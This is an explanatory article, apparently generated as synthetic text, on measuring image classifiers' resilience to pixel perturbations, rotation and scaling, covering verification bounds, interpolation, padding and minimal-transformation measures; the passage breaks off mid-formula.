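# Measuring the resilience of neural networks to rotation and scaling of their inputs

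## Resilience defined as the largest harmless change to the input

A neural network's resilience is how much its input can change before its answer changes. Most papers call this property robustness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that some authors equate the two terms, while some standards treat resilience as part of robustness. For image classifiers, this distinction matters less than the kind of input change being measured. Sensor noise alters each pixel slightly, whereas tilting a camera or moving it closer rotates or enlarges the whole picture. Researchers first developed exact measures for pixel-by-pixel changes. Rotation and scaling (enlarging or shrinking the image content) turned out to need separate measures.

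### Classifiers, scores and small changes

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores. For a greyscale image of 24 by 24 pixels, the input is 576 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier for handwritten digits outputs ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. Work in this area usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns max(0, z). *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, feed two neurons that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. At the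 input (0.5, 0.5) the neurons give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The output equals 2x₁ wherever x₁ exceeds x₂, and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. A large ReLU network is also piecewise linear, with far more pieces, and exact analysis depends on this structure.

Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can be read as probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of −1, 2 and 3 become 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214. The ranking of the classes stays the same.

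Networks trained only for accuracy are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones but produce radically different outputs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, credit this observation to Szegedy and colleagues (2014). Researchers usually measure how close two inputs are with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

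If the first pixel of a three-pixel image rises by 0.3, the second falls by 0.4 and the third stays the same, the change has an L1 norm of 0.7, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.4. If all three pixels rise by 0.3 instead, the norms are 0.9, about 0.52 and 0.3. The second change is larger by L1 and L2 but smaller by L-infinity. The choice of norm also affects which changes a search finds. In *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021), the smallest L1 changes that fool a digit classifier concentrate on a few pixels, while the smallest L-infinity changes do not. An L1 figure is hard to interpret without the number of pixels. A total of 5, spread evenly over an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is about 0.006 per pixel.

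### One input or every input

A local measure concerns one image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a network is locally robust at an image x, for a chosen norm and radius ε, if it assigns the same class to x and every input within distance ε of x. Tjeng and colleagues measure the same property by looking for the nearest input that the network gets wrong. The distance from x to that input is the minimum adversarial distortion of x.

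A global measure holds for all inputs that the network accepts. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) argues for such a measure because a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover a space with hundreds of dimensions, and robustness around the images checked does not imply robustness around others. However, no classifier with at least two classes can keep its answer under small changes to every input, because some inputs lie right beside the border between classes. Global definitions therefore cover only inputs on which the network is sufficiently confident. These still include meaningless noise that the network classifies confidently, since nobody has a formal description of which arrays of pixels are pictures of something.

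Global guarantees are harder to establish than local ones. According to Athavale and colleagues, a local proof concerns single runs of the network, while a global proof has to relate two runs, with neither input known in advance. A program that looks for a global bound therefore has no known image to start from, and an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, though run for another purpose, gives some idea of how much this slows verification. Their program took 3.52 seconds per MNIST image on average to determine local robustness. The average rose to 57.96 seconds when they calculated the possible range of each neuron without using the fact that the input lies close to a known image.

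Measures also differ in the kind of evidence they rest on. An attack searches for a harmful change. If it finds one, the network's resilience at that image is at most the size of that change. If it finds none, a better attack may still succeed, and Tjeng and colleagues note that later attacks broke several published defences. Testing runs the network on a collection of altered images and counts the errors, which gives an error rate for that collection but no guarantee for other images. Verification proves that no change within a stated limit is harmful. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier checks an enlarged set of possible outputs and leaves some cases undecided.

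Tjeng and colleagues used their complete verifier to determine exactly what share of test images have adversarial examples for one MNIST classifier. When every pixel may change by up to 0.1, an adversarial example exists for 4.38% of the images. The verifier proved that none exists for the rest, which no attack could have done.

### The bound Φ_m

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, wanted a figure of this kind for the whole network, for engineering reasons. If a network in a self-driving car has a guaranteed limit on the input error it tolerates, the people who build the sensors can work to that limit without knowing anything else about the network.

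Write p_j(a) for the softmax probability of class j at the input a = (a₁, …, a_d). The definition fixes a class m, a confidence factor α of at least 1, and a whole number k. An input a counts as confident if p_m(a) ≥ α · p_j(a) for every other class j. The maximum perturbation bound Φ_m is then the largest number for which the following holds:

For every confident input a and every change ε = (ε₁, …, ε_d) with |ε₁| + … + |ε_d| < Φ_m, at most k − 1 other classes are at least as probable as m at a + ε.

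With k = 1, this requires m to rank strictly above all other classes. With k = 2, one other class may tie with m or rank above it, so the network may already have changed its answer, and the bound marks the point where a second class does the same. Cheng and colleagues used k = 2 in their experiments. This is a looser criterion than "the answer stays the same", so their published bounds are at least as large as those for k = 1 would be.

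The factor α excludes borderline inputs. At α = 1, an input for which the network gives every class the same probability would count, and the bound could drop to zero. At α = 1.1, an image with probability 0.35 for "5" and 0.34 for "0" no longer counts, because 0.35 is less than 1.1 times 0.34. Cheng and colleagues' remark that α = 25 leaves only inputs whose class has a probability above 0.95 holds for two classes, where the minimum is 25/26. With ten classes, each of the other nine can have 1/25 of the top class's probability, so the minimum is 25/34, or about 0.74.

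To get one number for the whole network, Cheng and colleagues define Ξ as the minimum of Φ_m over all classes. The least resilient input in the least resilient class therefore determines Ξ, however rarely such an input occurs in practice. Even an odd pattern of grey that no camera will ever record can set the value, provided the network classifies it with high confidence.

### The bound as a mixed-integer program

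Φ_m is also the smallest total change that does harm, so it can be found by minimising |ε₁| + … + |ε_d| over all inputs a and all changes ε such that the network is confident in m at a, and at least k other classes equal or exceed m at a + ε. Cheng and colleagues rewrite this as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle such problems by branch and bound, which splits the problem on the whole-number variables and drops every branch that cannot improve on the best solution so far.

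Since a is unknown, the program has to contain two copies of the network with the same weights, one to compute the scores at a and the other to compute them at a + ε. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) describes the same arrangement for a related global question and tightens it with extra constraints between the copies.

The weighted sums inside a network are linear already, but the ReLU is not. For a neuron with incoming sum z and output y, the big-M encoding adds a variable b that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any value that y or −z can take:

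- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- z ≤ M·b and z ≥ −M·(1 − b)
- y ≤ z + M·(1 − b) and y ≤ M·b

These constraints make y equal to max(0, z). If b = 1, the second line requires z to be non-negative, and the first and third together give y = z. If b = 0, z cannot be positive and y must be 0.

Any large enough M is correct, but a needlessly large one slows the solver badly. To estimate how good a branch can get, the solver temporarily lets b take fractional values. Suppose z = −0.5, so that the true output is 0. With M = 1, the relaxed constraints allow outputs up to 0.25. With M = 10,000, they allow outputs up to 4,999.75, and the solver can rule out almost no branches with such a loose estimate. Cheng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic to calculate each neuron's range, layer by layer, from the known input ranges. In the two-neuron network above, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is large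 enough. The other sum, x₁ + x₂, is never negative, so that neuron needs no variable b. Tjeng and colleagues later made the solver faster still by using separate limits for the positive and negative sides instead of one symmetric M.

Linear constraints cannot express the exponentials in softmax, but the definition of Φ_m only compares probabilities with each other, so their shared denominator cancels. If s_j is the score of class j before softmax, then p_m ≥ α · p_j holds exactly when s_m ≥ s_j + ln α. The program therefore omits the softmax layer and applies the second inequality to the scores.

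A classifier with two pixels and two classes shows how α then affects the result. Suppose class 1 leads class 2 by 2a₁ − a₂. Lowering a₁ removes the lead with the smallest change to the input, because each unit of change in a₁ reduces the lead by two units. Inputs that only just qualify as confident have a lead of ln α. These inputs determine Φ₁, which is therefore (ln α)/2, or 0.048 at α = 1.1 and 0.265 at α = 1.7.

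The program also needs linear forms of the absolute values and the top-k condition. An auxiliary variable replaces each |ε_i| and must be at least ε_i and at least −ε_i. Minimising the sum of these variables makes each one equal to |ε_i|. For the top-k condition, each class other than m gets a 0-or-1 variable. At least k of these variables must equal 1, and a big-M constraint requires every class whose variable is 1 to score at least as high as m at a + ε. For ReLU networks, the optimum equals Φ_m. Cheng and colleagues approximate arctangent activations, so for networks that use them the program may return a value below Φ_m, which would understate the network's resilience rather than overstate it.

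To help the solver, the method computes tighter values of M from small MIPs that span a few layers. It also branches first on neurons near the input, since these influence all the later ones. For hard cases, it first finds one input that the network classifies confidently and the smallest harmful change to that input. The size of this change gives the global search a valid upper limit to start from.

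### What the solver returned

Cheng and colleagues computed Φ_m for controllers in two simulated tasks: a game in which an agent with nine sensors looks for apples and avoids poison, and a highway simulation in which a car overtakes others.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Class m | α | Φ_m | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1537 | 0.4 |
| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3006 | 0.3 |
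| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7666 | 0.1 |
| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2730 | 0.1 |
| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.6904 | 1.5 |
| Highway | 30 | 70 | 0 | 4.022 | 11.3475 | 421.58 |
| Highway | 30 | 70 | 3 | 78.0305 | 69.9109 | 86.40 |
| Highway | 45 | 70 | 2 | 13.5258 | 7.6226 | 124.46 |
| Highway | 60 | 70 | 2 | 2.2704 | 0.8089 | 2,246.8 |

In the agent game, the bound for class 0 rises with α, as it must, from 0.1537 to 1.2730. The ratio of the bound to ln α also rises, from about 1.6 at the lowest α to 2.4 at the highest, whereas it is constant in the two-pixel example. Comparing rows is risky because they differ in α and in the number and meaning of the inputs. The value of 69.9 in the highway task therefore does not mean its network is hundreds of times more resilient than one with 0.15. The table does not contain a value of Ξ because it covers only one or two classes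 per network.

The running times look worse on closer inspection. The network with 60 inputs took 2,247 seconds for a single class, even with a parallelisation of 360. Cheng and colleagues concede that their method sometimes needs a high α to finish, because a high α shrinks the set of inputs that the solver has to search. A bound at α = 78 therefore covers only inputs that the network classifies with very high confidence.

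The 2017 work defined a global bound for image classifiers but never computed it for one. Its experiments on digit images took one image at a time and tested whether that image's own bound lay below a given threshold, using networks with 576 inputs and 100 or 200 hidden neurons. For one image of a "0" and the larger network, the program with M = 10,000 reached the one-hour limit. It still timed out with interval arithmetic alone, and only the tighter bounds and branching rules brought the time down to 65.5 seconds. Two other cases remained unsolved under every setting. On some easy cases, the extra preparation increased the time from half a second to more than five minutes.

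Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen obtained global bounds for image networks in 2024 by fixing the permitted change and looking for the lowest confidence above which that change can never alter the class. They measure confidence by the lead in the scores, which is ln α above. Within three hours, their program narrowed this threshold to an interval of width 1.9 on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues verified a global property for networks with up to 500 ReLUs and up to 561 inputs, which is still small by the standards of image recognition.

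Local verification has moved much further. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools in this annual competition had converged on branch and bound combined with fast propagation of neuron ranges on graphics processors. The winner used a MIP only for smaller networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the same tool won again and that 3,164 of 3,373 problems were settled. However, for networks trained to be provable on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share of test images with a proof was still at most 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, and about 35% at 8/255.

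Cheng and colleagues end their paper by describing remaining work. They used the L1 norm for simplicity, but other norms could be used where an application calls for them, and solvers could become faster. They also note that perturbation bounds do not generally cover a network's resilience to scaling or rotation of its input, which can change many pixels at once and still leave the picture recognisable.

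## Why a perturbation bound misses rotation and scaling

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms compare two images one position at a time. Rotating or scaling an image moves its content to other positions, which appears in the norm as some pixels darkening and others brightening. The size of the measured change depends partly on how a program computes the transformed image.

### From each new pixel back to the old image

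A rotated image has to fill the same grid of pixels as the original. Moving every old pixel to its new place would not achieve this, because most of them would land between grid points. Enlarging an image to twice its size in this way would also leave three out of four new pixels empty. Programs therefore work backwards. For each pixel of the new image, they calculate which position in the old image its content comes from, and read off the value there. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the new value at column u and row v as

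I_x(T_κ⁻¹(u, v))

Here κ is the transformation parameter, such as an angle or a zoom factor. T_κ moves the content, and T_κ⁻¹ reverses that movement. I_x is the interpolation rule for reading a value from image x between its grid points.

If u and v are distances from the centre of the image, the old position (u₀, v₀) follows from simple formulas:

- For a rotation by the angle θ, u₀ = u · cos θ + v · sin θ and v₀ = −u · sin θ + v · cos θ. The matrix of T_κ⁻¹ has the rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ).
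- For scaling by the zoom factor κ, u₀ = u/κ and v₀ = v/κ. The matrix has the rows (1/κ, 0) and (0, 1/κ).
- For a sideways shift by d pixels, u₀ = u − d and v₀ = v.

The old position rarely coincides with a pixel. The most common rule, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

I_x(u₀, v₀) = Σ_k Σ_l x_{k,l} · max(0, 1 − |u₀ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v₀ − l|)

The sum runs over all columns k and rows l, and x_{k,l} is the old value of the pixel there. A pixel at least one column or row away from the position has weight zero, so at most four pixels contribute to the sum.

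A black image of 24 by 24 pixels has an upright white bar in the middle, 2 pixels wide and 20 long, which could pass for a handwritten 1. Black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels the value 1. Measured from the centre, the bar fills columns −0.5 and 0.5 and rows −9.5 to 9.5. If the image is rotated by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the inverse rotation maps the new pixel in column 0.5 and row 9.5, at one end of the bar, to column 1.45 and row 9.40 of the old image. The new value is a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. The two in column 0.5 are white but have a combined weight of only 0.05, and the two in column 1.5 are black. The pixel's value therefore drops from 1 to 0.05, although the bar still looks like a 1.

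Interpolation also blurs the image. If a program shifts the bar half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel back, the pixel values in each row of the bar change from 1, 1 to 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25. The bar is back where it started, but its L1 distance from the original is 20.

For a fixed angle, each pixel in the rotated image is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, and the weights do not depend on the picture. As the angle varies, the weights change with its sine and cosine, and the formula switches to a different set of four pixels whenever the point it samples in the original crosses a grid line. A pixel's value can therefore rise and fall again within a few degrees. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns sideways by 10 degrees. The pixel goes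 from black to white and then to grey.

### Padding

Near the border, the inverse map can lead to a position outside the old image, so the program needs a rule for filling in the missing values, called padding. It can fill the gap with black or grey, repeat the outermost pixels, reflect the image at its edge, or wrap around to the opposite side. For the bar, black padding is invisible because the background is black. Padding matters more for photographs. Shifting a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photograph sideways by 3 pixels exposes a strip of 96 pixels. If the old values there averaged 0.5, black padding in this strip alone adds 48 to the L1 size of the change in each colour channel.

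The choice of padding also affects measured resilience, so an artificial border can account for part of a network's apparent sensitivity to a transformation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained networks with either black or mirrored borders and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they tested with the other kind. Durand and colleagues tried to prove, for 100 CIFAR-10 images, that turning the camera sideways by up to 2.5 degrees never changes the network's answer. Their proofs succeeded for 34% of the images with black padding and 42% with reflected or repeated borders. At 5 degrees, they succeeded for between 7% and 9% of the images with each of the five kinds of padding.

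But lost content is not the main cause of errors. Engstrom and colleagues also placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing left the frame. For most images, they still found a combination of rotation and shift that fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

### The size of a small movement

Shifting the bar sideways by one pixel turns a column of 20 white pixels black and a column of 20 black pixels white, so the L1 norm of the change is 40. After a shift of 2 pixels, the old and new bars no longer overlap. Forty pixels have turned black and 40 others have turned white, so the norm is 80. A shift of 8 pixels also gives 80, because once the overlap is gone, the norm no longer depends on how far the bar has moved.

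For a small rotation by θ radians, a row at distance r from the centre moves sideways by about rθ pixels. Interpolation lowers a white pixel on one side of the bar by rθ and raises a black pixel on the other side by the same amount, so the row contributes 2rθ to the L1 change. The distances of the 20 rows from the centre add up to 100, so the total L1 change is about 200θ. At 5.7 degrees this is 20. A bound of 1 therefore guarantees the answer only for rotations up to 1/200 of a radian, or about 0.29 degrees. Enlarging the bar by just 1% also produces an L1 change of about 1, so the same bound covers little scaling either. Cheng and colleagues tested thresholds between 0.025 and 0.1 in their experiments on digit images. For the bar, a bound of 0.1 would cover a rotation of about 0.03 degrees.

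| Change to the bar | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by half a pixel | 20 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Shift by 2 pixels | 80 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Shift by 8 pixels | 80 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Rotation by 5.7 degrees | 20 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 72 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Enlargement by 10% | 10 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| Bar dimmed to half its brightness | 20 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
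| Extra white stroke, 2 by 10 pixels | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Bar erased | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

L2 and L-infinity have the same fault. L2 stops growing at the same point as L1, and L-infinity reaches its maximum after a shift of one pixel. By L1 and L2, laying the bar on its side is a smaller change than moving it 2 pixels, because the upright and flat bars share four pixels. None of the three norms can distinguish a short movement from a long one, because none depends on which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way would turn both into speckle but leave the distance between them unchanged.

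Real photographs show the same pattern. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, with bilinear interpolation, and plotted the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances between originals and copies. No pair fell within the limits that researchers normally set for these norms, even though people would see the same object in both images. The result depends on the size of the transformations, because bilinear interpolation is continuous and a small enough rotation stays within any limit. In their experiments, Rowe and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and by up to 0.3 on MNIST. For the bar, these limits correspond to rotations of 0.19 and 1.8 degrees. The same experiments treated rotations of up to 30 degrees as harmless.

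### Why a larger bound would not help

Looking for networks with much larger bounds does not solve the problem, as the last three rows of the table show. An L1 ball of radius 20 around the bar, meaning all images within that distance, contains the bar rotated by 5.7 degrees. It also contains the bar with an extra horizontal stroke at the top, which makes it a rough 7, so no network that classifies both digits correctly can have a bound above 20 at the bar. Including a shift by one pixel requires a radius of 40, and a ball that large also contains the empty image.

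The conflict is even clearer with the L-infinity norm. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. A network whose answer stayed the same within this radius of every image would have to give them all the same answer as the grey one. Yet this radius covers a sideways shift of the bar by only half a pixel.

Large balls also contain a lot of noise. Within an L1 radius of 20, every one of the 576 pixels can change by 0.035, up or down, independently of the others. When an image is rotated, the angle alone determines all 576 pixel values, so the rotated copies form a curve in a 576-dimensional space. Rotation, scaling and shifts in two directions together still have only four parameters. Durand and colleagues make the general point that a large enough ball may contain the transformed images but ignores the constraints that define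 them. When a network fails on such a ball, the harmful image is usually not a rotated copy of anything, so the failure doesn't show whether the network is resilient to rotation.

Two simple detectors show how much resilience to small pixel changes can differ from resilience to shifts. The first adds up all pixel values and outputs "bar" if the total is at least 39.9. It tolerates every shift that keeps the bar inside the frame, because the total stays at 40, but an L1 change slightly above 0.1 can change its output. The second adds up only the 40 pixels where the bar originally stood and outputs "bar" if their sum is above 20. It withstands every L1 change smaller than 20, but a one-pixel shift reduces the sum to exactly 20 and changes the output. Judged by its perturbation bound at this image, the second detector is about 200 times as resilient as the first.

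Engstrom and colleagues explain that researchers adopted norms because two images that are very close in a norm look alike, but that images can also look alike and be far apart. A norm bound can therefore certify robustness to tiny rotations, but it cannot rank networks by how much rotation they tolerate. Results on real networks confirm that robustness to pixel changes does not imply robustness to rotation.

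### Intensity scaling

Multiplying every pixel value by one factor λ leaves all content in place. Each pixel x_i changes by (λ − 1) · x_i, so the L1 size of the change is |λ − 1| times the total intensity. Dimming the bar to half its brightness gives a change of size 20, and dimming it to a tenth gives 36. The size grows steadily as λ moves away from 1, whereas the size of a shift saturates.

Even so, the norm can be completely misleading about the effect on a network. Suppose that a ReLU network has no biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. If λ is positive, the weighted sum of a neuron in the first layer becomes λz instead of z, and max(0, λz) = λ · max(0, z). All outputs of the first layer thus grow or shrink by the factor λ. The same then happens in the second layer and in every later one, so that the scores satisfy

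f(λx) = λ · f(x) for every λ > 0

The class with the highest score stays the same. When λ is below 1, the softmax probabilities move closer together but keep their order. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) calls this directional robustness and also derives it for convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Dimming the bar to 1% of its brightness is a change with an L1 size of 39.6, almost as large as erasing it, but every ReLU network without biases assigns the dimmed bar the same class as the original.

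Cheng and colleagues' global bound Φ_m would still be small for such a network. Suppose the network scores class m 10 higher than the next best class on the bar, and the confidence factor α is 1.1. The classification still counts as confident when this lead falls to ln 1.1, or 0.095, which happens when the bar is dimmed to 0.95% of its original brightness. The dimmed bar has a total intensity of 0.38. Removing the rest gives a black image, for which all scores are 0 and all classes tie. Φ_m can therefore be no larger than 0.38, even though no positive factor λ changes the answer.

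Biases destroy the invariance. A neuron with bias b computes max(0, z + b). When the input is multiplied by λ, it computes max(0, λz + b), but the argument above requires max(0, λz + λb). For example, a detector might add up all pixel values, subtract 10 and answer "bar" when the result is positive. If a bar at full brightness gives 30, the same bar at a quarter of the brightness gives 0, and the detector no longer recognises it. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) applies the same fact to weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by that constant only if its bias changes in proportion.

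The networks that Cheng and colleagues studied include biases, as most networks do, so their resilience to dimming has to be measured. Brightening is more complicated because pixel values cannot exceed 1. If a camera or program cuts off higher values, it no longer multiplies all pixels by the same factor, and even a network without biases may change its answer.

### The argument for keeping norm bounds

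Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge these objections in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, whose title refers to the family of norms that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity. They concede that the rotated copies of an image do not form a norm ball. They also report two general complaints from other researchers, that norm limits impose restrictions real attackers do not face and that they assume an attacker can control every pixel. They still defend norm bounds, for several reasons.

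One argument for norm bounds is that resilience to small pixel changes is a minimum requirement for networks in security-critical uses. Darkening a single white pixel from 1 to 0.85 is enough to fool the detector that tolerates every shift, and no test that uses only shifts would reveal this weakness. Rowe and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against rotations and shifts. It classified 82.31% of the test images correctly under the worst combination that a grid search found, but none when they attacked it with pixel changes of up to 0.031. Neither a norm bound nor a measure of resilience to rotation can therefore replace the other.

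Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally specify, in general, when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the judge would be worthless. This is a serious problem for defining a distance that agrees with human judgement. It matters less for measures of resilience to rotation and scaling, because the formulas above specify these transformations exactly. Someone still has to choose the interpolation, the padding and the largest angle, and the choice of angle does depend on meaning, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. But these choices are few and explicit, so they are easier to inspect than the opaque judgement of a second network.

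Side benefits are another reason to train networks for norm robustness. Mangal and colleagues cite work that links it to better transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task), decisions that are easier to interpret, and better handling of unfamiliar data. They also cite findings that it can improve robustness to changes outside the norm ball. These benefits do not make the norm a good measure of resilience to rotation, and the results of Engstrom and colleagues are evidence against such an improvement for rotation.

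Their most useful argument is that methods developed for norms carry over to rotation. The rotated copies of an image do not form a ball in the space of pixel values, but the permitted angles form an interval, such as −10 to 10 degrees, which is a ball on the line of all angles. Cohen and colleagues calculate how far each pixel can vary over such an interval and pass the result to a general-purpose neural network verifier. This supports the techniques behind norm bounds more than the bounds themselves, because the limit now applies to the angle instead of the pixels. If size is measured by angle, a rotation by 5.7 degrees is equally large whether the picture shows a thin bar or a crowded street. Wang and colleagues note that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 of 2020 also treats resilience to rotation and translation as a separate aspect, called spatial robustness.

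## The smallest transformation that changes the answer

With rotation measured in degrees, the perturbation bound of a single image has a direct counterpart: the smallest angle at which the network's answer changes. If f(x) is the class that the network assigns to image x, and g_x(θ) is the image after a rotation by θ, the minimal angle is

θ_min(x) = the smallest |θ| for which f(g_x(θ)) ≠ f(x)

The minimal angle is the smallest rotation, in either direction, that changes the network's answer. If the answer for an image first changes at 14 degrees clockwise and at 9 degrees anticlockwise, the minimal angle is 9 degrees. This measure is local to that image, so researchers usually average it over many images before they compare networks.

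### Minimal angle and minimal zoom

For scaling, the matching measure is the smallest |ln κ| at which the answer changes, where κ is the zoom factor. An unchanged image has κ = 1 and |ln κ| = 0. Doubling and halving undo each other, and |ln κ| is 0.693 for both, so they count as equally large. The plain difference κ − 1 would give 1 for doubling and −0.5 for halving, and its size would stay below 1 for any reduction but have no limit for enlargements. The choice of measure can also change which failure counts as the nearest. Suppose a network's answer changes at an enlargement by 1.3 and at a reduction to 0.75. The enlargement is the smaller change when measured by |ln κ| (0.262 against 0.288) but the larger one when measured by |κ − 1| (0.30 against 0.25).

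One can estimate the smallest rotation that changes a network's answer by trying 1 degree, 2 degrees and so on in both directions until the answer changes. This can overestimate the angle but not underestimate it, since the network may already fail at a smaller angle between two tested ones. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, point out that even a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps in which the network may fail. They therefore used a grid search to find an upper limit on the smallest such angle and a proof to find a lower limit. The table gives their averages over 200 test images. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

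| Network | Proved safe up to (degrees) | Failure found at (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 31.53 | 33.43 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10.65 | 30.81 |

The two limits are only 2 degrees apart for traffic signs but more than 20 degrees apart for CIFAR-10, which is too far to say which of the two networks is more resilient. The angles also refer to only one wrong class per image, chosen at random. Another class may overtake the right one earlier, so the smallest angle that changes the answer can be lower.

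The smallest shift is easier to find when shifts are limited to whole pixels, because an image allows only finitely many of them. Mohapatra and colleagues tried them all, which took about a second or less. The smallest shift that changed the answer averaged between 4.1 and 5.5 pixels for four MNIST networks and between 2.8 and 4.5 pixels for three CIFAR-10 networks.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) measured minimal changes for objects rotating in three dimensions. They rendered 30 three-dimensional models, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and classified the pictures with Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Starting from 100 correctly classified poses per object, they changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The medians were 10.31,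 8.02 and 9.17 degrees for the three axes of rotation, and 5.4% for the object's area in the image. A 5.4% increase in area is a zoom factor of 1.027, or a minimal zoom of about 0.026.

These medians probably contain two opposing errors. A hundred random angles over a full circle lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, so a finer search would find smaller harmful changes. But the starting poses were also random, and the network recognised only about 3% of random poses. Many starting poses may therefore have been close to ones it would misclassify, unlike the front view of a bus in an ordinary photograph.

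### The length of a path through transformed images

Real cameras tilt and move closer at the same time, so a measure should also cover combinations of rotation and scaling. Adding the angle to the logarithm of the zoom factor does not work, because the result depends on the unit of the angle. For example, one transformation might combine a 10-degree rotation with a log zoom of 0.3, and another a 20-degree rotation with a log zoom of 0.05. Their sums are 10.3 and 20.05 in degrees but 0.47 and 0.40 in radians, so the unit determines which transformation counts as smaller.

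Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, solved this by measuring every transformation by its effect on the image. Since the L2 distance between the original and the final image saturates, they instead follow the image along a gradual movement and add up the small L2 changes on the way. If γ(t) is a path of transformations that starts at t = 0 and ends at t = 1, and I_γ(t) is the image at time t, the length of the path is

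L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖d/dt I_γ(t)‖ dt

The geodesic distance d(τ₁, τ₂) between two transformations is the length of the shortest path from one to the other. Every image on the path has to be a transformed copy of the original, so the path can't take a shortcut by fading the object out in one place and in again elsewhere.

Shifting the white bar from the previous section sideways by one pixel has length √40, about 6.3, which equals the L2 distance between the two images. Each further pixel adds another √40, so an 8-pixel shift has length 8√40, about 50.6, and no shorter path exists if only sideways shifts are allowed. The direct L2 distance for the 8-pixel shift is only √80, about 8.9. Wasserstein and flow distances also count short movements as small, but they compare two images without a fixed family of transformations.

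The invariance score of a classifier f at an image I is the geodesic distance from the identity e, which leaves the image unchanged, to the nearest transformation that changes the answer, divided by the L2 norm of the image:

Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖ over all transformations τ with f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

The norm of the bar is √40, so shifting it sideways by n pixels gives a score of exactly n. Fawzi and Frossard call the average of Δ over many images a global score, but it is not a guarantee for any image outside the sample.

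To compute lengths, they need an exchange rate between parameters. For a scale parameter a and an angle θ, let ∂I/∂a be the rates at which the pixels change as a grows, and ∂I/∂θ the rates as θ grows. The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ mean multiplying two such lists pixel by pixel and adding the products. The metric matrix G then has the rows

- (⟨∂I/∂a, ∂I/∂a⟩, ⟨∂I/∂a, ∂I/∂θ⟩)
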